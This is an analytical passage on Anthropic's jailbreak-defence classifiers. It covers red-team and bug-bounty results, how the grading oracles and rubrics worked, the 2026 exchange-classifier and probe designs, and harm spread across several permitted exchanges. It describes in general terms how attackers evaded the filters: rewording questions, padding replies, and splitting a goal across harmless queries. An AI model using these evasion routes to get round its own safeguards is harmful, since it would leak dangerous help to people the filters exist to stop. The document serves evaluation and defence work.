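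The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying gaps. He is right about harms that need only one answer, and by that standard the programme found many apparent failures. Anthropic's goal makes more sense for weapons that take many difficult steps to build. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which should convey more than whether a jailbreak is universal.

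### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then built less strict classifiers for chemical weapons that needed less compute, and tested them automatically on 10,000 artificial attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

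The refusal rate is higher than average for harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of those that users asked, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 1.5% in an easier set.

No transformation in the automated test had produced answers to all ten of its questions. People did better in a public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

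The first programme had used a similar number of hours and found no universal jailbreak. One difference was that the challenge graded answers automatically, so participants could quickly learn whether an attempt had worked. Participants in the first programme mostly got feedback once and could then resubmit. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. A real attacker would have no grader and could check instructions only by trying to follow them.

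### Why the graders could find the filter's misses

In Barr and colleagues' notation, the red team looks for replies that the filter accepts (D(a) is true) but that aren't acceptable (G(a) is false). Since the red team doesn't know G, it needs a second oracle, O, and it records a miss when D accepts a reply and O rejects it. As with the second judges in the 2026 audit, O's accuracy on the replies it has to recheck, here the ones D accepts, matters more than its overall accuracy.

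Anthropic used a separate rubric for each question. An unguarded model answered the question five times, and a language model picked out the key phrases, grouped them by topic and merged them into one list. A grader translated disguised replies into plain English and counted the topics each one covered. It compared this count with α, the average number of topics in the unguarded model's answers, usually about two-thirds of the list. With 12 topics on the list, α would be about 8, so a reply in the first programme needed ⌈α/2⌉ = 4 topics to count as a success. The later automated test required only ⌈α/4⌉ = 2, but another model also had to confirm that the reply answered the original question.

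This oracle had information that a filter lacks. Anthropic had chosen the questions, so the grading could take into account what each attacker wanted and what a full answer looked like. Participants also had to supply plain versions of any disguised replies, which a real attacker is unlikely to do for a filter.

Grading could also take more time. With ten questions each, 113 reports contain at most 1,130 answers, not counting resubmissions. At that scale, it is practical to make several model calls per answer and have people read the most serious reports. Grading all of Claude's traffic this way would require a rubric for every question users ask.

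Searching for a filter's misses adds value when an oracle too slow or expensive to deploy can judge the cases that the search selects. Suppose careful grading costs ten cents a reply. Grading every reply from a service that produces ten million a day would cost $1 million a day, but a red team could grade 5,000 replies for $500. If 50 of those 5,000 were harmful and the filter had missed them, a grader that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 95 replies, 45 of them correctly. A person could check all 95 in about eight hours at five minutes each.

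The search matters as much as the grader in this example. If only one accepted reply in a million were harmful, a random sample of 5,000 would almost certainly contain none, so even a perfect oracle would not help find them.

Searching for attacks with a poor oracle can make the filter worse. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on automated attacks, but many of these drew replies that didn't answer the forbidden question, and including them reduced the classifiers' performance. The researchers had to keep only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer.

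### Answers that match the rubric but would not work

The rubrics were easier to beat than the filters. In the most serious reports, participants had often reworded a question until it no longer asked for anything clearly dangerous, or obtained replies so long that they covered many topics. When the researchers read these replies, they found that many contained the expected terms but not enough context for anyone to act on them. One reply printed in the paper gave a general account of laboratory methods that covered 5 of 12 topics, which would have passed the threshold of 4 in the example above.

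The researchers also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on other versions of the model. A version with no safety training gave a successful answer only 16% of the time, probably because so many prompts no longer contained the original question. Ordinary safety training lowered this to 14%, so most of the prompts failed even without the classifiers. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

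The rubrics measure how closely a reply resembles an unguarded model's answers, so they could give a low score to a correct method that the model never mentioned and a high score to a reply that repeated the model's mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its grading may have produced both false alarms and misses.

If the grader was too generous, the filters were stronger than the scores suggest, and the failure to find a universal jailbreak is more convincing. But if the grader missed working answers, a successful attack may have gone unrecorded.

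The challenge's grader, itself a Claude model, also erred by refusing to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants ran the grader again, and Anthropic regraded the answers of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

### The 2026 successor

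Further attacks showed that judging inputs and outputs separately was a weakness, because some replies looked harmless when read without their prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes three successive replacements. The first, an "exchange classifier", reads the reply together with the preceding conversation. The second saves money by using a small classifier to decide which exchanges a larger one should examine. The third replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that Claude's network already produces while writing.

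The table compares them with a version of the original design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
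| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds only about 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% figure from the 2025 paper. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

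The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, assuming attempts are independent. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance would be about 48%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions partway through the series, so the rows aren't fully comparable.

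The result also depends on who is searching for jailbreaks. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe's scores correlate less with the larger classifier's scores than a second external classifier's scores do, which probably explains why combining the probe and the larger classifier works well.

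A two-stage filter applies the red team's method to ordinary traffic. A fast oracle selects cases, and a slower one judges only those. As careful graders come to need less compute, developers can move them from testing into deployment. The red team then needs an even better oracle to find the failures the filter still misses.

Filters for newer models still need adjusting, both to block more attacks and to block fewer harmless requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts with a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers a known attack and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unknown one. A month later, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology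 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

### Harm spread over several exchanges

In a document about its safeguards, Anthropic says it expects the people it is most worried about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The 2025 paper includes a simple model of such a project, in which someone must complete N steps in a row. It assumes a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with half the detail. The most successful participant had got full detail on six questions out of ten, so the model gives a user of the guarded system a 60% chance of full detail at each step and a 40% chance of half. The chance of completing a step is then

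0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 7.7% with an unguarded model (0.95⁵⁰) and 0.0002% with the guarded one (0.77⁵⁰), about a 36,000-fold reduction. The paper's own simulation produced a median reduction of 100,000-fold.

Most of this protection depends on assuming that one failed step ends the project. If the person had two independent tries at each step, the figures would be 88% and 6.6%, only about a 13-fold reduction. The paper calls its model illustrative and acknowledges that people could probably recover from some errors by asking again.

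Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. A person might ask several questions that students and professionals also ask, then combine the answers into something no filter should allow. In the notation above, G(a₁), G(a₂) and G(a₃) may all be true while the three answers together are unacceptable. A filter that classifies each exchange separately can get every one right and still miss this harm, so making it more accurate won't help. A stricter threshold would mostly block the students and professionals.

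The exchange classifier evaluates a reply in the context of its conversation but doesn't connect separate conversations. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline and has suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off its filters. Such investigations would miss a user whose exchanges were all acceptable.

A test for this kind of harm should therefore judge everything one person obtained in pursuit of one goal. The first programme did this in part by combining each participant's reports. But it still graded each answer against the rubric for one forbidden question, so it couldn't detect a goal reached through permitted questions. A reviewer would have to read the whole record and decide what the person could now do that they couldn't have done without the model. At five minutes per exchange, an expert would need five hours to judge a record of 60 exchanges.
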